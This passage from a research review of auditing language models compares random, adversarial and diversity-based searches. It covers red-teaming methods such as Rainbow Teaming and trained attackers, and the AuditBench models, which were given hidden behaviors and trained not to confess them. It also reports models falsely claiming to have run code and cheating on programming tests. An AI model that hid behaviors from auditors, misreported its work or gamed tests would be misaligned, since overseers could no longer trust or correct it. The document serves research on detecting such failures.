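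| Mathematical typesetting code | Makes up the results of running a program | A mathematics dataset where such code is common and 65% of the answers use a Python tool |
| "iPhone 13" | Refuses to answer | Several examples that refuse technical questions about the phone |

A match like this doesn't prove that the data caused the behavior, so Murray and colleagues tested this for the invention questions by training new models. Removing the examples that reject false claims made the models less likely to deny true ones, and adding examples that accept true claims had the same effect.

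Failures triggered by a cue in the prompt are clustered, so directed search could help if many unknown failures have such cues. But the clusters may not follow the topics on an auditor's list. Formal wording, for example, can occur with any subject, so a search organized by topic would not reveal it as a cue. An auditor might do better to vary wording and format as well as subject.

A developer can also examine the training data before sampling any responses. If nearly all the formal prompts come from a coding dataset, formal prompts about other subjects are worth testing more. This is close to Hamlet and Taylor's suspicion testing, and it doesn't require anyone to have seen the failure. But the evidence that patterns in training data cause such failures comes mainly from one open model, and outsiders can't check the training data of most leading models.

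### How broad a principle can be

Both methods are directed searches, because a written principle or rubric determines the score, but neither requires the auditor to specify the context. Nobody told the software to ask about prison tools or to use formal language, for example. The methods are therefore well suited to an auditor who can name a behavior but doesn't know when it occurs, as with the Qwen model that claimed to have run code.

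They would help much less with a behavior that none of the principles or rubrics describes, such as the goblin habit. An auditor could add more principles, but each one would need its own search. At about 100,000 queries per search, 12 principles would take 1.2 million queries. If the auditor in the worked audit divided the budget equally among them, each would get only about 8,300 responses. Böhme and Paul cite a related result by Arcuri and colleagues, who showed that random testing scales better with the number of targets than a method that searches for one target at a time.

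A broader principle would cover more failures with one search. The broadest might be "the assistant should not do anything its developer would object to". But a score can guide a search only if it ranks responses consistently, which is harder with a vaguer principle. SURF uses a detailed rubric for contradicting the user, with several defined levels of severity, examples, and an instruction to give nonsensical prompts a low score.

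Even carefully written principles can leave the judge without a clear answer. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 queries that forced models to trade off one principle against another. They found thousands of cases where the specification contradicted itself or was open to interpretation. A search guided by a vague principle could collect such cases, because the highest scores might go to responses that reasonable judges would score differently. An auditor can check for this by having two different judges rank the same random responses. If their rankings barely agree, the score isn't yet reliable enough to guide a search.

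Even with consistent scoring, a search with a broad principle tends to follow whichever failure it finds first. Suppose that an auditor ran SURF on the model in the worked audit with a perfect judge that flagged all three hidden behaviors, and that the first prompts resembled ordinary use. The first batches of 15 runs contain 5,400 prompts. These would produce the common behavior about five times, but would have only about an 8% chance of producing either of the rare ones. The weights would then favor the attributes of the prompts that produced the common behavior. The auditor could tell the judge to ignore that behavior and restart the search, but the search would still have no scores to guide it until one of the rare behaviors appeared or a response came close enough to earn a partial score.

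A broad principle is more useful for judging a random sample, where the judge only has to flag odd responses and doesn't have to steer a search. Once the judge flags one, the auditor can write a narrower principle and search for the contexts that trigger the behavior. For example, a single Russian reply to an English question is enough to suggest the rule "the assistant should answer in the user's language". The auditor could then use either of these methods to look for the kinds of question that make the model break that rule.

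## When diversity finds more than adversarial search

A search that follows a score tends to concentrate on whichever failure it finds first. A diversity heuristic favors tests unlike those already run. It needs neither a score nor a description of the failure, so in principle it suits an untargeted search. Software testers have argued for years about how much it helps in practice.

### Running the test farthest from the others

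The best-known version is adaptive random testing. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) covers 140 papers on the method from 2001 to 2017. The method relies on the observation that inputs that make a program fail tend to be close together. The neighbors of an input that passes will therefore probably pass too, so a tester whose last test passed should try somewhere else.

Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, give the example of a program that takes two numbers between 0 and 10. It checks whether their sum is greater than 3, when it should check whether the sum is greater than 4. The program fails whenever the sum is between 3 and 4, which is a narrow strip across one corner of the input square. A random tester who has already tried 2.2 and 2.2 might try 2.1 and 2.1 next, and would learn very little from it. Their method avoids this as follows:

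1. Run one random test.
2. Draw ten candidates at random.
3. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest test already run.
4. Run the candidate for which this distance is greatest.
5. If it passes, add it to the past tests and return to step 2 with ten new candidates.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers from 0 to 10, the past tests are 2 and 7, and three of the candidates are 3, 5 and 9.5. Their distances to the nearest past test are 1, 2 and 2.5, so the tester would choose 9.5 from these three.

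Chen and colleagues tried this on 12 short numerical programs with deliberately added errors. Adaptive random testing needed 1% to 52% fewer tests than ordinary random testing to reach the first failure. It saved at least a third of the tests on nine programs, but less than 2% on two others.

The saving should depend on whether the failing inputs form blocks, strips or isolated points. In the worked audit, the clustered behavior is like a block. The scattered behavior is like a set of isolated points, so spreading out the tests doesn't help find it. An accidental cue such as formal wording is more like a strip, because it is narrow in one respect but can occur with any subject.

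Even perfect spacing can't save much more than half of the tests. Suppose the failing inputs form one region that contains a share θ of all inputs, and the tester has no idea where it is. Each test has a chance θ of landing in the region, so the chance that any particular test is the first to do so is at most θ. With a perfect method, that chance would equal θ for every test, so the method would always find the region within 1/θ tests and would need about half that many on average. Random testing needs 1/θ on average. The best result in the experiment, 52%, is within the margin of error of what a perfect method would achieve.

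### The dispute over cost

Arcuri and Briand (2011) concluded in *Adaptive random testing* that the method is of little use in most situations. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 deliberately altered programs. They criticized earlier studies for relying on simulations or on programs with unreasonably high failure rates, and objected that the method's distance calculations took far too long. On a program that classifies triangles, a standard exercise, random testing found failures in a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long.

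The number of distance calculations grows quickly because the tester has to compare every candidate with every past test. With ten candidates each time, n tests require about 5n² calculations. For one of Chen and colleagues' programs, the method needed about 800 tests instead of 1,380, which works out to about 3.2 million calculations, or 5,500 for each test saved. If failures were 100 times rarer, the tester would need about 100 times as many tests and 10,000 times as many calculations. Later versions of the method organize the past tests so that the nearest one is quick to find, which makes the amount of computation grow much more slowly.

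Arcuri and Briand also found that, in a small test set of fixed size, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely than random testing to reveal a failure. Even perfect spacing helps little when there are few tests, because random ones rarely land close enough together to be redundant. If a program fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs, 100 random tests have a 9.5% chance of finding a failure, and 100 perfectly spaced ones have at most a 10% chance.

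In *Testing insights*, Bertrand Meyer replied for a group that had extended the method to object-oriented programs. Meyer agreed that total time matters more than the number of tests. The group had reported that its version usually needed fewer tests to find the first fault but took 1.6 times as long on average. But Meyer rejected any conclusions drawn from artificial faults, arguing that changing a plus sign to a minus sign produces something like a typing mistake, whereas the interesting faults come from errors in a programmer's reasoning. This objection applies equally to the original evidence for the method, because Chen and colleagues had added their errors in much the same way.

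The computation needed to measure distances matters much less for language models, because each test requires so much more. Suppose an auditor represents each prompt by an embedding of 1,000 numbers and uses the method to choose 100,000 prompts. The 50 billion distance calculations would require about as much arithmetic as a model with 100 billion parameters uses to write one reply of 500 tokens. Computing embeddings for the million candidates would take more, perhaps as much as 200 replies, which is 0.2% of the computation needed to test the 100,000 chosen prompts.

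### Whether similar prompts fail together

A distance measure that takes little compute is useful only if it predicts behavior, and the evidence on language models is mixed. Broadwater and Broadwater could predict which prompts would fail later, partly from their similarity to prompts that had already failed. Many of the failures that Murray and colleagues found also persisted after rewording.

But some failures depend on details that barely affect a measure of meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 always got "Is 2+5=7?" wrong and never got "Isn't 2+5=7?" wrong. An adaptive random tester who had tried the second question would avoid the first because the two are so similar. Formal wording creates the opposite problem, because prompts that share this cue may differ so much in meaning that the tester would treat them as unrelated.

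The rule could also favor strange prompts. The candidate farthest from everything else may be a garbled message or a request in a rare language, and choosing too many of these would leave fewer responses to cover ordinary use. An auditor can limit this by drawing candidates from real conversations and filtering out nonsense.

### Covering combinations

Combinatorial testing replaces distance with a list of attributes and tries to cover every combination of values within each small group of attributes. A common choice is pairwise testing, in which every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of every other attribute. This makes sense if most failures depend on only one or two attributes.

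An auditor could use it to make a large attribute grid more manageable. The earlier grid of 50 topics, 50 languages and 50 formats has 125,000 full combinations, but 2,500 prompts are enough to cover every pair. To do this, number the values of each attribute from 0 to 49 and write one prompt for each combination of a topic and a language. Its format number is

format = (topic + language) mod 50

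which means adding the topic and language numbers and subtracting 50 if the result is 50 or more. Topic 30 in language 25, for instance, gets format 5. Any topic and format determine exactly one language, and any language and format determine exactly one topic, so every pair appears exactly once.

An auditor who drew 2,500 combinations at random would cover only about 63% of the pairs. This advantage over random selection matters when each test takes a lot of resources, as with a coding agent that needs its own codebase. It nearly disappears with 100,000 responses, because a random selection would then include each pair about 40 times.

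Testing a pair of attributes once can miss its failures. A conventional program that always fails on some pair of settings will fail the first time a tester tries that pair, but a language model that fails on 30% of prompts with a certain pair of attributes will pass a single test 70% of the time. The 2,500 prompts also cover only 2% of the full combinations, so they would probably miss a failure that occurs only with a particular combination of topic, language and format.

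### Keeping one prompt for each cell

Adaptive random testing compares inputs, while novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley developed for evolutionary algorithms, compares behavior. The software keeps an archive of past behaviors and scores each new candidate by its average distance from the most similar ones. It then makes small changes to the candidates with the highest scores and repeats the process. For an audit, the behavior could be the model's response, so the search would build on prompts that led to unfamiliar responses. Auditors wouldn't have to decide which responses were bad until they reviewed the archive. But the search could fill the archive with harmless variety, such as many different poems.

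Quality-diversity search adds a score. The auditor divides the possible prompts into cells, for instance by topic and style, and the archive keeps the best prompt for each cell:

1. Put some starting prompts into their cells.
2. Pick a prompt from the archive and have a model mutate it, perhaps by rewriting it in another style.
3. Run the new prompt on the target model, and have a judge score the response.
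4. Work out which cell the new prompt belongs to. If the cell is empty, or if the new prompt scores higher than the one already there, put the new prompt in the cell. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Return to step 2.

A prompt competes only with others in its own cell. If the best prompt about medicine scores 0.9 and the best about housing scores 0.3, both stay in the archive. A mutation of the housing prompt that scores 0.4 can then replace it. A search that kept only the highest-scoring prompts overall would drop the housing prompt and continue with medicine.

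Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) applied this to language models, searching for prompts that led to harmful responses. ("Red teaming" means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) Rainbow Teaming's grid combined categories of harm with styles of attack, such as slang or role play. Ruby Teaming extended the method with a memory of earlier successes.

These searches are directed, because they choose the prompt for each cell by its harm score, but they are more varied than a search for a single worst case. However, the grid's attributes limit what counts as different. If none of them covers the language of the response, a prompt that gets a Russian answer to an English question will compete with ordinary prompts on the same topic, and the judge may give it a low harm score.

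### Comparisons with the same budget

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, trained models to write attacks and compared several ways of rewarding them. Their grid had 14 categories of harm and 11 styles, which makes 154 cells. Their own method, QDRT, trains four attackers and divides the styles among them. Each attacker is told which cell to aim for, and its reward is

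P(harm in the right category) × P(right style) × P(unsafe response)

where judge models supply the three probabilities. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the reward is 0.36. An attack that succeeds in the wrong style earns very little.

The table shows the share of the 154 cells that each method's prompts covered. The three reinforcement learning methods used the same number of evaluations.

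| Method | What it favors | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | The best prompt in each cell | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | The same, with a memory | 58% | 82% | 54% |
| Attacker before reinforcement learning | Resemblance to example attacks | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| REINFORCE | Unsafe responses | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets | Unsafe responses and prompts with different embeddings | 74% | 75% | 80% |
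| QDRT | Unsafe responses in an assigned cell | 96% | 98% | 98% |

REINFORCE, which rewarded only success, ended with lower coverage than the attacker it started from. This is fairly direct evidence that optimizing for a score alone can narrow a search. Rainbow Teaming's low figures are less informative because it started from a much poorer set of prompts than the trained attackers.

Wang and colleagues measured success on the grid they had used to train QDRT, which gave QDRT an advantage over the other methods. Its lead held when a different judge relabeled the styles, but that judge used the same list. A cell also counts as covered if it contains any prompt, even one that gets a harmless response. The average score per covered cell was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for all three reinforcement-learning methods, so QDRT gained mostly by filling more cells rather than by finding worse failures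 within them.

A search can also keep groups of prompts without a fixed grid. ToxSearch-S puts similar prompts into "species" as the search proceeds. Each species has a leader, its highest-scoring prompt, and prompts compete for space mainly within their own species. In the first paper on the method, *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026), Shelar and Desell reported a peak toxicity of 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, over five runs each. The prompts found with species also covered more topics.

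That advantage in peak toxicity did not recur in a later comparison. In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) ran ToxSearch, ToxSearch-S and RainbowPlus, another successor of Rainbow Teaming, seven times each, with 1,000 evaluations per run. The peak scores were too close to tell apart, so searching for variety didn't clearly make the worst failure it found less severe, although seven runs could easily miss a moderate difference.

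Shelar and Desell measured the diversity of the 50 most toxic prompts from each run in two ways, and no method ranked first on both. RainbowPlus had the greatest spread, the average distance between two prompts. ToxSearch-S had more clusters than RainbowPlus, where a cluster is a group of at least three prompts close together.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Search A finds 50 very different prompts, with a distance of 0.8 between any two. Search B also finds 50 prompts, but they fall into ten groups of five, with a distance of 0.1 within a group and 0.8 between groups.

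| | Average distance | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Search A | 0.80 | 0 |
| Search B | 0.74 | 10 |

Search A has no clusters because none of its prompts has a close neighbor. But an auditor who wants as many different leads as possible should prefer Search A. Search B gives fewer leads but more evidence that each one is repeatable.

### When the measure of similarity changes

The results also depend on how the software determines whether two prompts are alike. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compares two measures, one based on the distance between embeddings and the other on a model that classifies whether one prompt implies the other. It combines each measure with two ways of forming groups. In the first, every member has to be close to the group's leader. In the second, groups can grow by chains, so A and C can end up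 together because both resemble B, even if they don't resemble each other.

They first grouped 3,139 prompts from earlier searches. With chains and embeddings, 1.7% of the grouped prompts were off-topic for their group. With chains and implication, 80.6% were off-topic, mostly in one very large group. They then ran each combination ten times with 2,000 evaluations, along with a search that had no groups. The table gives the median over the ten runs.

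| Similarity measure | How groups form | Number of groups | Average score of the top 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Close to a leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Close to a leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Chains | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | No groups | – | 0.60 |

One search kept only two groups, yet it tied for the highest score. The results varied too much between runs to establish which way of forming groups scores better, but they show that the number of groups is a poor predictor of the score.

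The average score also doesn't measure how varied the failures are. The two searches with chains both averaged 0.80, but their highest-scoring finds differed in variety. The search with embeddings had 21 groups from 20 topics. The search with implication had 70 ungrouped prompts from only seven topics, and 34 of those prompts came from the same starting prompt.

The top 50 prompts became more alike over time in all five searches. Keeping separate groups in the population didn't stop the best prompts from converging.

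### How a trained attacker narrows

Training an attacker to succeed can make it repeat itself. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this over 24 training updates in three separate runs. In each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. The defender, a smaller model, answered them, and a classifier decided which attacks had worked. Training then made the attacker more likely to write attacks like the successful ones. After every second update, Tava also trained the defender to resist those successful attacks.

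To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests and calculated the average distance between attacks for the same request. The table gives this distance after the last update, as a percentage of its starting value. Success is the share of first attempts that worked against the original, untrained defender.

| Run | Spread | Spread, adjusted for length | Success before training | Success after training |
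|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 72% | 4% | 73% |
| 2 | 60% | 67% | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 62% | 71% | 0% | 81% |

The spread fell to about 62% of its starting value on average, while success rose greatly. Part of the fall may be due to length, since the attacks grew longer during training and longer texts tend to look more alike. Among attacks of similar length, the spread fell to about 70%.

The mix of successful attacks also changed. Tava's software sorted them into seven families of strategy, and one family grew from 14% of the successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. The runs differed, though, and this family made up 79% of the successes at the end of the first run but only 32% at the end of the third.

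In two of the runs, the spread rose well above its starting value before narrowing. After eight updates, the first run had a success rate of 42% and slightly more variety than at the start, while the third had a success rate of 35% and had lost about a fifth of its variety. An auditor who trains an attacker could therefore use versions saved at several stages of training, instead of only the last.

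Bullwinkel and colleagues had already reported a similar loss of diversity, and Tava reproduced it with other models. Tava didn't include a comparison with a fixed defender or a reward that favored variety, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the loss or how to remedy it.

The training method has another limitation for untargeted search. It compares the 16 attacks on each request with one another, so it learns nothing from a group in which all succeed or all fail. At the start, only 39% of the groups contained both successes and failures. If the score counted only the clustered behavior from the worked audit, and the prompts resembled ordinary use, only about 1 group in 10,000 would contain a success. The attacker wrote 36,864 attacks in each full run. At that rate, a run would include 0.2 examples of the behavior on average, so training would probably never begin to improve the attacker.

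### Diversity in the worked audit

Suppose the auditor lists 2,000 contexts and collects 50 responses in each, which uses the whole budget of 100,000 responses. The chance of finding the clustered behavior then depends almost entirely on which contexts are on the list.

| How the list treats the narrow context | Chance of seeing the clustered behavior | Chance of seeing the scattered behavior |
|---|---|---|
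| Includes it as a separate cell | Practically certain | 63% |
| Includes it only within tenancy disputes | 3% | 63% |
| Leaves it out | 0% | 63% |
| No list, random sampling | 45% | 63% |

If the narrow context has its own cell in the grid, the probability that all 50 responses miss the behavior is 0.7⁵⁰, or about 1 in 56 million. If the grid instead has one broad cell for tenancy disputes, only 1 in 500 prompts in that cell falls in the right context, so 50 responses probably won't include any from that context. The grid is therefore better than random sampling only if the auditor is at least 43% to 45% sure that the exact context is on the list.

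Without such knowledge, the auditor should use more contexts and fewer repeats. Suppose that real use divides into 50,000 contexts of equal size, one of which triggers the clustered behavior, and that the auditor picks contexts at random:

| Contexts tested | Responses in each | Chance of including the right context | Chance of seeing the clustered behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50 | 4% | 4% |
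| 10,000 | 10 | 20% | 19% |
| 50,000 | 2 | 100% | 51% |
| Random prompts | 2 on average | 86% | 45% |

Perfectly even coverage beats random sampling by only six percentage points. It ensures that at least one prompt falls in the right context, but each response there still has a 70% chance of not showing the behavior. In practice, the gain would be smaller because no auditor can divide real use so neatly.

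Diversity has a much larger advantage if the context is rare in real use but is still on the auditor's list. Suppose the same behavior occurs in a context that makes up only 1 in 5 million prompts. Random sampling would have a 0.6% chance of finding it, while two responses in that context would still have a 51% chance. At ten million responses a day, real users would encounter it about four times a week. Whether it is worth so much of the budget depends on how harmful it is.

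### When each approach finds more

Adversarial search has an advantage when the auditor wants one severe example, and diversity when the auditor wants many kinds of failure. A simple model shows where the balance changes. Suppose the target model has M clustered failure modes, and a diverse search has a chance d of finding each. An adversarial search uses s responses and, at best, finds one failure mode. With n responses in total, the diverse search finds more failure modes on average if

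M × d > n / s

In the worked audit, n is 100,000 and the most even coverage gives d = 0.51. If an adversarial search takes 10,000 responses, the auditor can run ten of them, so diversity finds more once there are at least 20 failure modes. If each search takes the whole budget, as Rahn and colleagues' searches for one principle would, two failure modes are enough. This comparison favors adversarial search by assuming that every search succeeds and that the auditor has a suitable score for each one. But a single search could reveal several failure modes, and diversity would then need a larger M to find more.

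The next table lists the conditions that favor each approach, and whether anyone has tested them.

| Condition | Better choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Failures lie close together, and distance predicts behavior | Diversity over random sampling | Tested on programs, where it saved up to about half of the tests; only indirect evidence for language models |
| Failures occur in contexts that are rare in use but on the auditor's list | Diversity over random sampling | Inferred from the arithmetic |
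| There are many separate failure modes | Diversity over adversarial search | Inferred; experiments on language models measured the variety of prompts, not the number of failure modes |
| Nobody can score the failure | Diversity or random sampling | Inferred from how the searches work |
| One severe failure matters most, and a reliable score exists | Adversarial search | Tested on language models for named behaviors |
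| Failures are equally likely on every prompt | No choice of prompts helps | Follows from the definition |

The last two entries for diversity over other methods matter most in an untargeted search, and both are inferred. Wang and colleagues, Shelar and Desell, and Tava all used a score for known kinds of harm. Their experiments are good evidence that a search for high scores can become repetitive, but they didn't measure how many undescribed failures a more varied search would find.

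An auditor can check whether distance predicts behavior before relying on it. For several known failures, the auditor can collect responses to the nearest other prompts and to the same number of random ones. If the model fails more often on the nearby prompts, distance helps predict failures. If it doesn't, the auditor could try another measure, such as one that compares wording and format instead of meaning, or go back to random sampling.

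## Testing search strategies on planted behaviors

Researchers compare search strategies on failures they planted themselves, because nobody can count the natural failures a search missed. But a strategy that finds planted failures may not be good at finding natural ones. Software testers have run into the same problem.

### Planted bugs in programs

The fuzzing benchmark Magma puts real bugs that had already been fixed back into recent versions of programs. A small check next to the faulty code, called a canary, records when a fuzzer "reaches" or "triggers" the bug. A fuzzer reaches a bug when it runs the faulty code, and triggers it when the input also meets the exact condition that makes the code go wrong. Detecting the bug is a third step, because a triggered bug doesn't always cause a crash.

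In *The Impact of Magma* (2026), Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues report a trial of the latest version of Magma, which has 127 bugs. In 24-hour campaigns, three fuzzers together reached 77 of the bugs and triggered 43, so they ran the faulty code for the other 34 without triggering those bugs. Likewise, an audit of a language model can include the right prompt and still get a response that doesn't show the behavior. The original paper, *Magma* (2020), describes a mode that stops the program as soon as an input triggers a bug, which gives the fuzzer a perfect oracle.

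Planting real bugs takes a lot of work, and 57 of the 138 bugs in the previous version no longer fitted the updated programs. Other researchers use software that inserts artificial bugs automatically. A typical artificial bug crashes the program if four particular bytes of the input equal a fixed number.

Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, tested eight fuzzers on programs with planted bugs, using over 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found most of the planted bugs, but none of the 50 or more natural bugs that people had already reported in the same programs. The comparison was partly unfair, because most of the natural bugs needed a memory checker that the researchers hadn't switched on, and 17 needed different command-line options. Years of earlier fuzzing had probably also removed the easy natural bugs.

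Even so, the planted bugs were unusually easy to reach. In three of the programs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. The software had inserted them along a route that a known input took through the program. To reach two natural bugs in one of these programs, a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions off that route.

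A fuzzer can also find planted bugs by exploiting how they were made. The fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs on its own, and 655 when Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of the constants in each program's code. The list contained many of the numbers that trigger the planted bugs, but it would help much less with a natural bug that depends on a calculation over several parts of the input.

### How AuditBench works

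In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others need a particular context. For example, one model favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

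Each behavior was planted in two ways. One set of models was trained on 3,000 conversations that showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other set was trained on 40,000 invented documents about researchers observing the behavior in PRISM-4.

Many of these models admitted the behavior when asked. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report confession rates of about 51% for models trained on documents and 9% for those trained on conversations. They therefore trained the models not to confess, with two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained them on confessions that another model had rewritten to remove the admission. KTO also used the original confessions as negative examples, and reduced the rate to 1% or 2%. Combining the 14 behaviors with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

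The auditor is a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent. It can always chat with the target model and set its system prompt, and in most runs it gets one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it narrows its findings to at most ten guesses, and a judge that knows the planted behavior decides whether any is right. The auditor ran 16 times for each combination of model and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

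| Additional tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used by hand | See the next three rows | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion in batches | The target continues raw text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling in batches | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches | The target continues a reply whose opening words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
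| Petri | Gives the agent 50 transcripts from audits with Petri's standard seeds | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adjusts the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Like honesty steering, four other tools read or altered the target's internal activity. These five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and then undergone SFT. They made little difference on the equivalent models trained on conversations, and did slightly worse than chat alone on models whose behaviors were hidden with KTO.

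The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the document models with SFT, but 22.2% on the conversation models with KTO. On the latter, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Which sampling tools helped

The three best tools use the same sampling methods as by-hand versions that didn't help at all. In the batch versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, with an optional hint from the agent, and software runs them all and returns the results together. Agents rarely did this on their own. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion by hand, the agent never used it.

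This experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of more samples or of leaving the assistant's usual role, so it is weaker evidence for sampling widely than it appears. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't hold the number of responses constant. The agent's 25,000-token limit excludes tool output, so an agent with a batch tool could see far more of the target's responses. They also didn't test a batch of varied prompts in ordinary chat, the closest equivalent to the random and diverse searches an auditor would run on a real model.

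Text completion also benefited from the way the behaviors were planted. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Given the overall rate of 58.0%, its average on the conversation models must have been about 31%. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4's odd behavior may well write something similar when it continues raw text. Natural failures usually don't come from training on such documents, so this result resembles AFL's success with the list of constants.

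User sampling seems more likely to be useful elsewhere, because it can reveal the context that triggers a behavior as well as the behavior itself. The agent rarely discovered the favoritism toward Anthropic's staff through chat alone. When it had the target write users' messages, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as an Anthropic employee and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the document model with SFT and 14 of 16 on the conversation model with SFT. The same method might expose accidental cues in a real model's training data, though AuditBench doesn't test that.

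Petri's transcripts helped the agent find some behaviors but made others harder to find. The agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them. But it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs with them, down from 60. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which none of the 14 behaviors closely resembles.

### From evidence to a diagnosis

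Agents sometimes missed the right answer even when a tool gave them good evidence. One model grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this pattern directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for cheating.

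Misleading evidence also used up the agents' time. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those faults. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the target about a third as many messages of their own, and half of these agents used the messages to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

AuditBench's agents knew there was a hidden behavior to find, but the auditor in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) could also report that there was none. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, saw a few of a model's answers to questions such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?" and had to describe any hidden behavior without a list of candidates. The paper tested the 14 AuditBench models that had been trained on documents and then with SFT, along with copies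 trained to imitate them, which confess more readily than the originals.

When the system prompt pressed the model to state a goal, the auditor identified at least the topic of the original models' behavior in 38% of trials with three answers and 80% with 20. For the copies, the figures were 78% and 87%. Identifying the exact behavior was harder, and even with 50 answers the auditor succeeded in 62% of trials for the originals and 49% for the copies. It typically noticed that a model promoted animal welfare, but not that the model withheld information from users who might harm animals.

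The auditor often reported a hidden behavior in a model that had none. Given 50 answers from the unmodified Llama under the same system prompt, it correctly reported no hidden behavior in only 8% of trials. Llama's answers tended to describe a made-up goal, such as keeping users engaged, which the auditor treated as real. Under two gentler system prompts, the auditor was correct about half of the time. AuditBench has no comparable figure, because all of its models have a planted behavior.

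### Testing by training instead of prompting

The training method that Kane and colleagues propose, called limited-parameter finetuning, avoids the search for prompts altogether. They reasoned that a model which already has a behavior in some context should need only a small adjustment to show it everywhere. They measure this as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behavior.
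2. Train the model on them for 100 steps, but update only a randomly chosen fraction p of the trainable parameters.
3. Have a judge score the model's responses to new prompts at regular intervals.
4. Repeat with all the trainable parameters, and divide the first score by the second.
5. Do the same with a model that lacks the behavior, or with examples of an unrelated behavior, and compare the ratios.

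Suppose training all the parameters brings both a suspect model and a control to a score of 80. If training only 5% of them brings the suspect to 60 and the control to 8, the ratios of partial to full score are 0.75 and 0.1, and the suspect probably had the behavior already. The fraction trained, p, matters because no model learns the behavior if p is too small, and every model does if it is too large.

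The first test compared five small models with planted behaviors to five matching controls. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the two groups, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished every model from its control. The method also worked on seven AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples showed only related behaviors, not the planted ones. For instance, the examples for a model trained to be skeptical of AI laws were dismissive of safety checks inside AI companies.

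Kane and colleagues chose those seven from 13, keeping the ones that showed their behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. The other six failed this check, so the method has been tested only on the behaviors that were easiest to see. Their failure also means that an auditor could miss some planted behaviors because the planting barely worked.

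The results on natural behaviors are more encouraging. With 5% of the parameters, the ratio for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's false claims to have run code was 0.64, compared with 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. The method also distinguished Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, from two models that don't.

Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method misses a behavior or raises a false alarm, and they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. They also don't know how closely the examples must match the hidden behavior. The method doesn't show which context triggers the behavior, and each set of examples tests only one suspicion.

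### How the rules of the test affect the results

AuditBench repeatedly reminds its agent that the target model has a planted behavior, so the agent never has to decide whether a model has one. The benchmark also doesn't penalize wrong guesses. If the agent used all ten guesses in every run, a success rate of 35.5% would mean that about one in 28 guesses was correct. That could be acceptable in a benchmark, but in a real audit someone would have to investigate the other 27.

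Only the one planted behavior counts in each model, which puts strategies that find many different things at a disadvantage. An agent that found the planted behavior and five real flaws in Llama would score the same as one that found only the planted behavior, and an agent that found only the five flaws would score zero.

The AuditBench models had a serious flaw that nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues had a model scan 11,060 of the agents' transcripts for unintended behavior. In about a fifth of them, the target had finished its reply and then made up the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO to hide their planted behaviors, and the cause was an error in their training data. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. Their scan was an untargeted search, and it worked, although the flaw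 it found was very common. An agent that reported the flaw during the benchmark would have received no credit. Agents also have instructions to ignore formatting artifacts, so an agent might have dismissed it.

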